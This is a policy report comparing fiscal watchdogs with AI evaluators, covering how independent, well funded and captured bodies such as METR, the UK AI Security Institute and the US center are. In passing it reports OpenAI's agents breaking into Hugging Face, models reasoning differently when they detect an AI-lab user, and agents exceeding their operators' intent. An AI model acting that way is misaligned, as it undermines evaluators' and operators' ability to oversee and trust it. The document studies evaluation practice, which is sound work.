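# How Public Evaluators of AI Judgment Can Stay Independent: Evidence from Fiscal Watchdogs

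## What fiscal watchdogs and AI evaluators do

An independent fiscal institution, or fiscal watchdog, is a public body that checks a government's budget plans and the economic forecasts behind them, and publishes what it finds. It has no power over the budget. Similarly, an AI evaluator is an organisation, other than the developer, that tests or reviews an AI system and reports the results. The oldest fiscal watchdog dates from the 1930s, and dozens of countries now have one. AI evaluation is much newer, but governments and companies already want a lot from it. Both have to stay independent of a party that holds most of the information they need.

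### Fiscal watchdogs

To prepare a budget, a finance ministry has to estimate how fast the economy will grow, how much tax that growth will bring in, and what a new pension or tax cut will cost. If it overestimates growth, planned spending looks affordable and the deficit looks small until revenue falls short, perhaps after an election. A fiscal watchdog reviews those estimates, or makes its own, and tells the public whether the official ones are plausible.

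The usual definition of a fiscal watchdog comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) describes a publicly funded, independent body, under the statutory authority of the executive or the legislature, that provides non-partisan oversight and analysis of fiscal policy and, in some cases, advice. It looks ahead, whereas an audit office examines money already spent. "Non-partisan" here means free of political influence altogether, while a bipartisan body balances the parties against each other. The OECD groups its 22 principles under nine headings: support for the body within its own country, independence from party politics, mandate, money and staff, dealings with parliament, access to government information, openness about its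 own work, communication, and evaluation by outsiders.

Belgium has had a watchdog since 1936, the Netherlands since 1945, Denmark since 1962 and Austria since 1970. The United States created its Congressional Budget Office in 1974. In the mid-1990s some economists suggested that independent bodies might work for budgets as they had for central banking, and the idea gained force when the 2008 financial crisis left many governments with large deficits and little credibility. *From fiscal watchdogs to fiscal advocates* (Casey, 2024) counts 29 OECD countries with a watchdog by 2021. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the widest recent count, 54 worldwide at the end of 2024, more than double the number in 2010. Europe led, partly because European Union rules require independent oversight of budgets. The growth of the past decade has come from emerging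 markets, which went from 12 watchdogs in 2014 to 21 in 2024. Jamaica's opened in January 2025. Still, fewer than half of the countries that set themselves numerical limits on debt, deficits or spending have a watchdog.

*Independent fiscal institutions* (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical clustering to sort the OECD countries' watchdogs into four groups by task and staff size. Small fiscal councils have fewer than ten staff under a board of about seven. They check whether the government keeps to its own budget rules and, in many cases, whether its forecast is reasonable. Parliamentary budget offices mostly serve the legislature, usually with a single head and more than 50 staff. They typically produce costings, which are estimates of what a bill or policy would add to the budget or take from it. Official forecasters write the economic forecast that the government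 uses. This group has only four national or regional bodies, including the Dutch Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility. Medium-sized councils, such as Spain's, do some of all these tasks except writing the official forecast.

| Institution | Type | Began work | Budget (2020 or 2021) | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Council of Estonia | Small council | 2014 | $80,000 | 3 |
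| Irish Fiscal Advisory Council | Small council | 2011 | $0.8 million | 6 |
| Spain's Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility | Medium-sized council | 2014 | $8.7 million | 54 |
| Korea's National Assembly Budget Office | Parliamentary budget office | 2003 | $15.1 million | 138 |
| US Congressional Budget Office | Parliamentary budget office | 1975 | $57.3 million | 264 |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Official forecaster | 2010 | $3.7 million | 34 |
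| Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis | Official forecaster | 1945 | $16.8 million | 122 |

The American office has about 700 times the budget of the Estonian one, so the term "fiscal watchdog" covers both a small research institute and a body of three people. The groups are also approximate. Spain's authority is placed with bodies that have 10 to 20 staff because its tasks resemble theirs. A body's cost depends mostly on its mandate (the written statement of what it must, may and may not do). Producing forecasts and costing every major bill takes a large staff, while commenting on someone else's forecast costs little.

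### AI evaluators

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. That description fits only part of the field, because governments, charities and universities also evaluate AI systems, and their reasons differ.

The American government institute, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Among non-profits, METR investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Transluce studies how models behave under different conditions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) names the defence contractor Booz Allen as one of many companies that evaluate AI systems for paying clients.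 The remaining evaluators are academics. Stanford's RegLab runs trials of AI in public agencies, and Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies.

What an evaluator can find out depends on its access to the model, the model's internal workings, usage records, incident reports and staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire among them. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*,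 2026). Lawmakers have also begun to write the profession into law. California was the first American state to do so, with two acts in September 2026.

### Testing a model and judging its judgment

Most of this work happens before a model reaches the public, and most of it measures what the model can do. To test hacking ability, for example, an evaluator builds a mock company network, sets the model a target inside it, and counts how often the model reaches the target. The result matters a great deal for safety, and it hardly depends on who will use the model later or for what.

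Real-world judgment is the quality of the decisions and advice an AI system gives in actual use, as opposed to its scores on set tests. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't show whether it passes over good job applicants. A high score on a test of reading CVs doesn't show this either, because the outcome also depends on what the recruiter does with the model's ranking. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives a medical example. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, can establish that a tool correctly identifies the patients who would benefit from a treatment, but not whether patients get healthier in a hospital that buys the tool, which also depends on factors such as whether doctors follow its advice.

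Measuring the effect of an AI tool requires comparing cases handled with it against similar cases handled without it. RegLab did this with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor, in a randomised trial of a generative AI assistant that helped officials establish the facts in unemployment-benefit claims. The officials liked the assistant, and their work looked better than the department's historical record. But compared with the control group, the assistant saved no time, which was the effect the researchers had set out to find. It may have made decisions more consistent between officials, which a satisfaction survey would not have shown. Of the seven evaluation methods that Ho and colleagues compare, from benchmarks to audits, only pilots and randomised trials can show that a system caused a result.

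Such trials are rare, and an organisation that grades its own system can easily choose measures that leave out what matters. The US Department of Homeland Security uses a predictive tool to flag travellers and cargo as potential threats. It reported that the tool exceeded its target on every performance measure, but none of the measures covered accuracy or false alarms. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at Booz Allen, says many commercial evaluations similarly leave out how often a model introduces security flaws into software, or how much its responses vary from prompt to prompt.

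Another reason to doubt that test results carry over into use is that a model's answers, unlike a budget forecast, can change depending on who seems to be reading them. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. As Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an evaluator is less likely to notice when this happens.

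### Capture and where it comes from

A watchdog is captured when its choices serve a party it should be independent of. This can happen without an order, since the watchdog may learn to avoid questions that cause trouble. An AI evaluator can be captured by a developer, a government or a political movement.

A developer can use its control of the product to restrict evaluation. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with its own experts in AI governance, that was about to license a new AI platform when it found a clause in the contract forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been boilerplate, in which case other customers will have signed it without reading it so closely. Friendliness can also weaken scrutiny. Chiodo worries that embedded evaluators get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff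 on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

A government can change an evaluator's mandate. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus from safety evaluation towards competitiveness and national security. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had meanwhile run a pilot called ARIA, which tested seven AI applications with expert reviewers and with testers who used them in realistic settings. The two groups often disagreed about how risky an application was, which suggests that neither view is enough on its own. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that the planned further rounds were under way. Elected governments are entitled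 to change their agencies' priorities, and nothing here suggests that anybody altered a finding. But when a minister can change at short notice which systems an evaluator examines, the evaluator's choice of subject will tend to follow the government's interests.

A political movement can influence an evaluator through the people who work there. Critics of METR point to its staff's ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom rank AI among the gravest dangers. If most of an evaluator's staff come from one such circle, they may all sincerely think the same risks are worth testing and overlook the same others. Curi also reports a separate criticism, that Paul Christiano, the spouse of one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That is a conflict of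 interest, meaning a financial, personal or professional tie that could bias an evaluator or reasonably appear to. The tie here is to a developer, and a conflict of interest can exist without capture. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others in the field add that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well placed to judge what models can do. The critics in Curi's account object to the ties but do not point to a finding that the ties changed.

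### Independence in law, in practice and in reputation

People who argue about whether a watchdog is independent often mean different things by "independent". Independence in law means protections set out in statute, such as a fixed term for the head, a right to information and a separate budget. Independence in practice means the watchdog can choose its work, get its data and publish what it likes. Perceived independence means the public and politicians believe the watchdog is independent.

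Spain's fiscal authority rests on an organic law, a kind of statute that is hard to amend, but the law has been difficult to put into practice. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues report that public administrations refused the authority's data requests several times or answered late, which caused it to miss its own legal deadlines. In 2016 it took the central government to court. The government then dropped a rule that had sent every request through an intermediary and had allowed information classed as "auxiliary" to be withheld. The finance ministry still has to approve new posts. The authority published its methods as well as its reports from early on. Spain's experience suggests that a watchdog has to build its reputation early, because one that first appears to be controlled by the government will struggle to change that impression.

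Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility ranks among the most independent watchdogs in the OECD, but the law requires it to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy. Casey points out that this includes the Chancellor's figures for future public spending, even when they are unrealistically low.

International comparisons of fiscal councils mostly cover their legal arrangements. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) records formal arrangements but not how closely anyone follows them, according to its technical manual. The 54 councils it lists are therefore functioning bodies with the right legal form, but some probably work much more freely than others.

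AI evaluators have very little legal independence. The most concrete American federal requirements for evaluating AI rest on executive orders and White House guidance, which each new administration can withdraw. A private body like METR has to secure its independence in practice through its own rules, such as refusing the labs' money. The attacks on METR show that such rules may not be enough to protect its reputation.

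### Why compare them

Fiscal watchdogs and AI evaluators are comparable first because both often know less than the bodies they examine. The OECD principles assume that a government will often know more than its watchdog, however well funded the watchdog is. In an extreme case, Chile's first fiscal council, an advisory body set up in 2013, relied on the finance ministry both for its data and for the calculations it needed to check the ministry's compliance with the budget rule. An AI evaluator is in a similar position. The developer has the model, the logs and the engineers who know where the problems are, and it decides which of these an outsider may see. More documents do not necessarily help. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to staff.

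The OECD describes fiscal watchdogs' influence as persuasive rather than coercive. Alonso and colleagues describe three ways this persuasion works. Regular scrutiny discourages governments from tricks such as a spending spree before an election. Independent forecasts make the consequences of a policy public, so a reckless one does some damage to the government's reputation. When a watchdog supplies forecasts or assessments to the budget process, the finance ministry has less room to get around the rules. AI evaluators outside government likewise have few means of stopping a release. They publish, if their agreement with the developer lets them, and hope that customers, journalists and lawmakers take notice. Because fiscal watchdogs and these evaluators rely on persuasion, they lose nearly all their influence if people stop believing them.

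Fiscal watchdogs have been in this position for much longer, through many changes of government, and economists have studied them. In the European Union, for instance, countries with an independent fiscal council tend to have more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. There is no comparable record for AI evaluation.

There are still large differences. A fiscal watchdog checks a government, which must present its budget to a parliament and can be legally required to hand over its figures. An AI evaluator usually checks a private firm, which can refuse access unless a law or contract requires it. The firm sells the same model in many countries, so no single parliament can set the terms. The timing also differs. Budgets are annual, and people can later compare the forecasts with the actual figures to see who was right. A developer may change or replace its model within months, possibly before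 the evaluator has finished assessing the old one.

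## The case for a public evaluator created by law

A private company can refuse to let anyone evaluate its AI system. One remedy is to copy fiscal watchdogs closely. A parliament would create an AI evaluator by statute, fund it from taxes, give it a right to developers' information and leave it free to publish. Supporters argue that markets supply too little evaluation, that only a law can force a developer to grant access, and that the public has more reason to accept the judgment of a body that answers to its elected representatives. The closest existing bodies, in the UK and the US, match this design only in part.

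### Why markets supply too little evaluation

A published evaluation fits economists' definition of a public good well. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to keep out people who haven't paid. If one hospital pays for a trial of a diagnostic tool and the results are published, every other hospital can read them for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

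Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this mathematically in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, writing a system's score as s = q + ξ + ε/B. Here q is the system's true quality, which can't be observed directly, ξ is any systematic bias in the test, ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. A higher B reduces the effect of the noise. Raising B costs money, because it requires recruiting experts, writing questions and checking that the answers haven't leaked into training data. A planner who cared about everyone would keep spending until the last dollar produced a dollar of benefit to society. A private producer earns only a fraction α of that benefit, so it stops sooner. Suppose another round of work on a test costs $1 million and is worth $4 million to everyone who relies on the scores. If α is 0.2, the producer would earn only $800,000, so it wouldn't do the work.

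The spending also has to continue, because questions become less useful as models improve. A question is best at distinguishing between models when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known language test, within 18 months of its release. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions cost disproportionately more because fewer people can write them. A public AI evaluator would therefore probably need a growing budget, whereas a fiscal council can manage with a steady one because the question it answers, whether the growth forecast is plausible, stays roughly the same every year.

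This is a good argument for subsidising evaluation, but a weaker one for having the state carry it out. In the model, more money reduces the noise but doesn't change the bias term ξ, and capture would mostly show up as bias. Esposito and Zhang don't ask for a state monopoly either. They recommend "sustained public or quasi-public investment" together with independent governance, and they want evaluators to publish their procedures but keep the questions secret, because developers can train on published questions. Readers therefore have to take part of an AI evaluator's work on trust, whereas a fiscal watchdog can publish its whole calculation, so doubts about independence are more damaging to an AI evaluator.

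The shortage is probably worse for tests of real-world judgment than for benchmarks. In a trial like the one RegLab ran on unemployment claims, the host agency takes on much of the trouble, while every other agency can learn from the result. The vendor has little reason to pay for a study that may show its product saves no time.

### Access and legitimacy

*Public vs Private Bodies* by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compares nine audit regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft, radio devices, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were poorly understood, and outsiders could get badly hurt. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio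 devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors.

Applying the same logic to advanced AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests that require full or partial access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could do the rest, including audits of a company's management and tests based only on a model's answers. Stein and colleagues advise regulators to guarantee access, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of audit staff, funded by a mix of taxes and industry fees. Their study describes who audits what, but they say it does not measure how well each regime works, and flying, for example, may be safe for reasons that have little to do with who inspects the aircraft.

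Spain's fiscal authority could take the government to court over withheld data because a law entitled it to that data. An evaluator that tests a model by invitation has no similar right if the developer withdraws the invitation.

Legitimacy is another reason to create the evaluator by law, though it is harder to define. An evaluator that spends its year on bioweapons rather than biased hiring tools has chosen which harms matter most, and voters cannot question a private group about that choice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: others can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on this test, partly because the agency can order recalls. An evaluator that could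 only publish would inform the public about developers but leave the consequences to others. The evaluator itself could still meet all three conditions, because a parliament could read its reports, summon its head and change its mandate.

In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" acting for the public. The federation complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since two governments also test leading models, though with the companies' consent.

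### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has been testing models since November 2023. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its account of its first year, describes four areas of work: misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The work on society included whether AI advice is "safe and beneficial", which is very close to real-world judgment. The institute first ran automated tests, which took a few days. If a result was worrying, experts looked more closely, sometimes by comparing people using the model with people who had only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It thought the science was too young for it to certify any system as safe.

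The government changed the name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. That moved it further from evaluating AI judgment in everyday matters such as hiring. Its best-known results are about capabilities. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that, in the institute's hacking tests, the tasks that leading models could be relied on to finish had been getting twice as long every five months from late 2024 onwards. He added that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

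The institute has no statute of its own. It is part of the government and tests models by agreement with their developers. According to ABC News, its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which works out to roughly $80 million a year. That is more than the budget of any of the fiscal watchdogs compared earlier, but ministers could cut it without repealing a law.

The AI Security Institute also works closely with the people in power. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In October the institute co-issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release promoting the government's own measures. It would look odd if the deputy head of a fiscal watchdog also advised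 the finance minister, or if the watchdog co-issued the budget announcement. But this closeness also helps the institute get heard. It wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

### The US center

The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its priorities changed, as the previous section described. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 told all agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

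This second renaming seems to have changed mainly the vocabulary. NIST, the center's parent agency, describes the remit on the official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is close to the remit that SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, reported after the first renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements to test their systems. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. A fiscal watchdog that had to renegotiate its access to data whenever the finance minister changed priorities would not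 count as independent under the OECD's principles.

The center receives $10 million a year and has had no permanent head since July. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) names NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting replacement.

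Control has meanwhile moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the commerce secretary invited two White House officials in the spring to co-manage the center, and that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to work under them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House arrangement had begun informally.

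By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold the center's findings to please the industry. No one has shown that a finding was changed, but outsiders could hardly detect a change while the reports remain unpublished.

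| Protection | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Own statute | None | None; a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 |
| Protected budget | None; roughly $80 million a year | None; $10 million a year |
| Right to information | None; tests by agreement | None; tests by voluntary agreement |
| Fixed term for the head | None in law | None in law; two directors left between April and July 2026 |

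The bill in the table comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as putting the center into law and authorising money for it, though Congress would still have to appropriate that money separately. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company may be acting in the public interest, or it may prefer a single federal evaluator it already knows to several unfamiliar ones.

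### International bodies

An evaluator that belonged to many governments would be harder for any one of them to capture. So far, international arrangements are limited. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum soon after they were founded and began testing models together. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments have a role in deciding which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards.

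The UN General Assembly has gone further by setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Member states appoint its forty experts from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and the panel reviews evidence rather than testing models. In its preliminary report, published in mid-2026, the panel warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, reply that the panel's own claims about what AI can do "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores, and that it does not explain how it corrects for this. They also object that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and that it contains no declarations of members' interests. They do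 not call any of this evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel should say how far it trusts each kind of evidence. But a body that does no testing can only weigh evidence that others produce, and much of that comes from developers. Chile's first fiscal council depended on its finance ministry in the same way. Most of the critics' remedies, including pooled contributions, a conflict-of-interest committee and a firewall between the scientists and the UN secretariat, would protect the panel from its funders and from governments. They would do little to reduce its dependence on developers, which is likely to last until somebody else pays for independent tests.

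### The government as an interested party

The main objection to a public evaluator is that governments are not neutral about AI. They build it, buy it, and count on it for growth and military strength. In a statement to Parliament, Narayan reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, but also promised a Britain that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". A month later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) offered help for home-grown AI firms and protection from AI threats in a single package. In the United States, the Commerce Department houses the evaluator and also promotes American business. Tucker and colleagues recount how the department's export-control directive of June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, until officials reversed it at their own discretion. A developer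 subject to such orders has reasons to stay on good terms with the department that are unrelated to the quality of its tests.

Hatheway (2026) makes a related complaint in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She allows that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous, but argues that it is not independent of industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's point of contact. A government that wants its national champions to win and an industry that wants light scrutiny can easily agree on a lenient evaluator.

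Some supporters answer that closeness to power is useful. In the American case, they argue that moving the center nearer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. The British institute adds that state evaluators can use national security expertise that private groups lack. Without that expertise, few outsiders could responsibly test whether a model helps to build a weapon. These are fair arguments for a government adviser, but they do little to support a public evaluator, because its readers need to know that it would publish a result the president disliked.

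The other answer, which draws on fiscal watchdogs, is better. A government has a direct interest in its own budget forecasts, probably a stronger one than in the reputation of any AI company, yet dozens of countries have set up public bodies to check those forecasts. They separated the watchdog from the ministry in law, with protections like those in the table above. On this view, the failings of CAISSI are a reason to give it the same legal separation. A statute doesn't guarantee independence, and some governments have retaliated against fiscal watchdogs that angered them, but it at least forces a government to act against the watchdog openly.

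The parallel with fiscal watchdogs is weaker when all the main parties want a national AI industry. A budget always has an opposition that wants to hear that the figures are wrong and will usually defend the watchdog, but an evaluator with bad news about the AI industry may have few defenders in parliament. Secrecy makes this worse, because legislators can't easily defend findings they aren't allowed to read. Hatheway herself proposes a network of evaluators in universities and non-profits instead of a single state body. They would have their own computing power and be funded by both public money and philanthropy, so that no one funder has too much influence.

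## The case for donor-funded evaluators under disclosure rules

Part of the network that Hatheway wants already exists. METR and Transluce, both American non-profits, test leading AI models and publish the results without statutory backing. Their supporters want to build on that by having donors pay for evaluation, keeping developers' money out or at least disclosing it, and having each evaluator publish any tie that might bias it, so that readers can decide how far to trust the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has turned the idea into a written standard called AEF-1. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that organisations that share so many donors and former industry staff can call themselves independent.

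### What non-profits can do without a law

Creating a public evaluator takes a long time. By June 2026, the bill to put the American center into law had passed only a House committee. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and publicly disagreeing with them. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

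METR did a longer review in the autumn, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that estimate could both alarm a regulator and please an investor. The disagreement about the threshold is therefore better evidence of independence, because it shows that an evaluator with no legal powers can contradict a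 company whose cooperation it needs. Outsiders still can't tell what METR decided to leave out.

Non-profits such as METR can also hire without outside approval, whereas Spain's fiscal authority needs the finance ministry's approval for new posts. METR's *Careers* page offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, and hiring at those salaries is expensive. In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in the coming year, which is half the annual budget of the American government's center.

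METR says its donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. It refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct, but it does use a significant quantity of free tokens, which let it run the companies' models without paying. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. A non-profit can therefore have reason to please a government as well, although METR would presumably survive the loss of any one of these funders.

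Other evaluators have set different funding rules. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows money from developers and their employees, within limits and with disclosure, and donations from those employees made up more than a third of its revenue in 2025. Apollo Research, one of the organisations now working inside OpenAI, generally charges the parties it works for. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should follow larger, established industries, where people expect to be paid fairly for their work. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and any additional grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

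| Evaluator | Payment from AI developers | Donations from developers' employees | Staff with ties to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money; uses free tokens | Refuses them | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Transluce | May accept it with disclosure; had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Accepts and discloses them | Recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it |
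| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a market-rate fee | No rule in its published norms | Recuses anyone with a financial interest |

All three depend on readers believing what they say about themselves. Disclosure is practical here because it needs no regulator and lets a well-qualified person with an awkward past keep working. Readers can decide for themselves whether to discount the findings because of that past. But disclosure only works if evaluators disclose the right things.

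### What AEF-1 requires

The forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, and METR contributed to the standard. The people who have to follow the rules therefore wrote them. This is common in a young profession, where few others know the work, but it is a reason to read the rules closely.

AEF-1 covers control, access, analytic freedom, transparency and conflicts of interest, and comes with a checklist that evaluators complete for each evaluation. The company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation. The checklist items on conflicts cover equity stakes and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider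 or one of its direct competitors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out what the forum wants on the remaining subjects, at least for evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people had signed it when it came out in September. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, including to systems, data, tools and offices, and to be able to talk to employees one to one. Companies could withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

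Analytic freedom means the evaluator picks the methods and draws the conclusions. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. They also want evaluators to have reliable funding and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, even when a reasonable method produces an unflattering result. For transparency, evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. A company could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

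Current practice falls short of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and published in October, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the veto meant they did not have full editorial control. They expected different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR published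 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The disclosure rule worked here, since readers know roughly how much they are missing. But they still can't check the reasoning, so they have to rely more on the people who did it, which makes the rules on conflicts of interest more important. AEF-1 also relies largely on self-reporting, since the evaluator fills in the checklist about itself, whereas the OECD's principles for fiscal watchdogs include evaluation by outsiders.

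### METR's own test

METR also uses a more general test. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment. Staff should then imagine publishing all of it and ask whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would have "materially less trust" in the result.

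METR's test has an advantage over a list of prohibited relationships because it can catch ties that nobody thought of when drafting the list. Suppose an evaluator left a developer six months ago. If a checklist asked only about current employment, she could truthfully answer "no" and the review would end. Under METR's test, her colleagues would have to consider whether she still owns shares, how she left, and whether she wrote the evaluation's conclusions or only maintained the servers.

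However, METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think of a colleague's ties. People in a small field may find a former job at OpenAI so ordinary that they underestimate how it looks to everyone else. The test also covers only the staff on one assessment, so a tie that the whole field shares, such as a common set of donors, could easily go unmentioned.

### Donors, investors and staff

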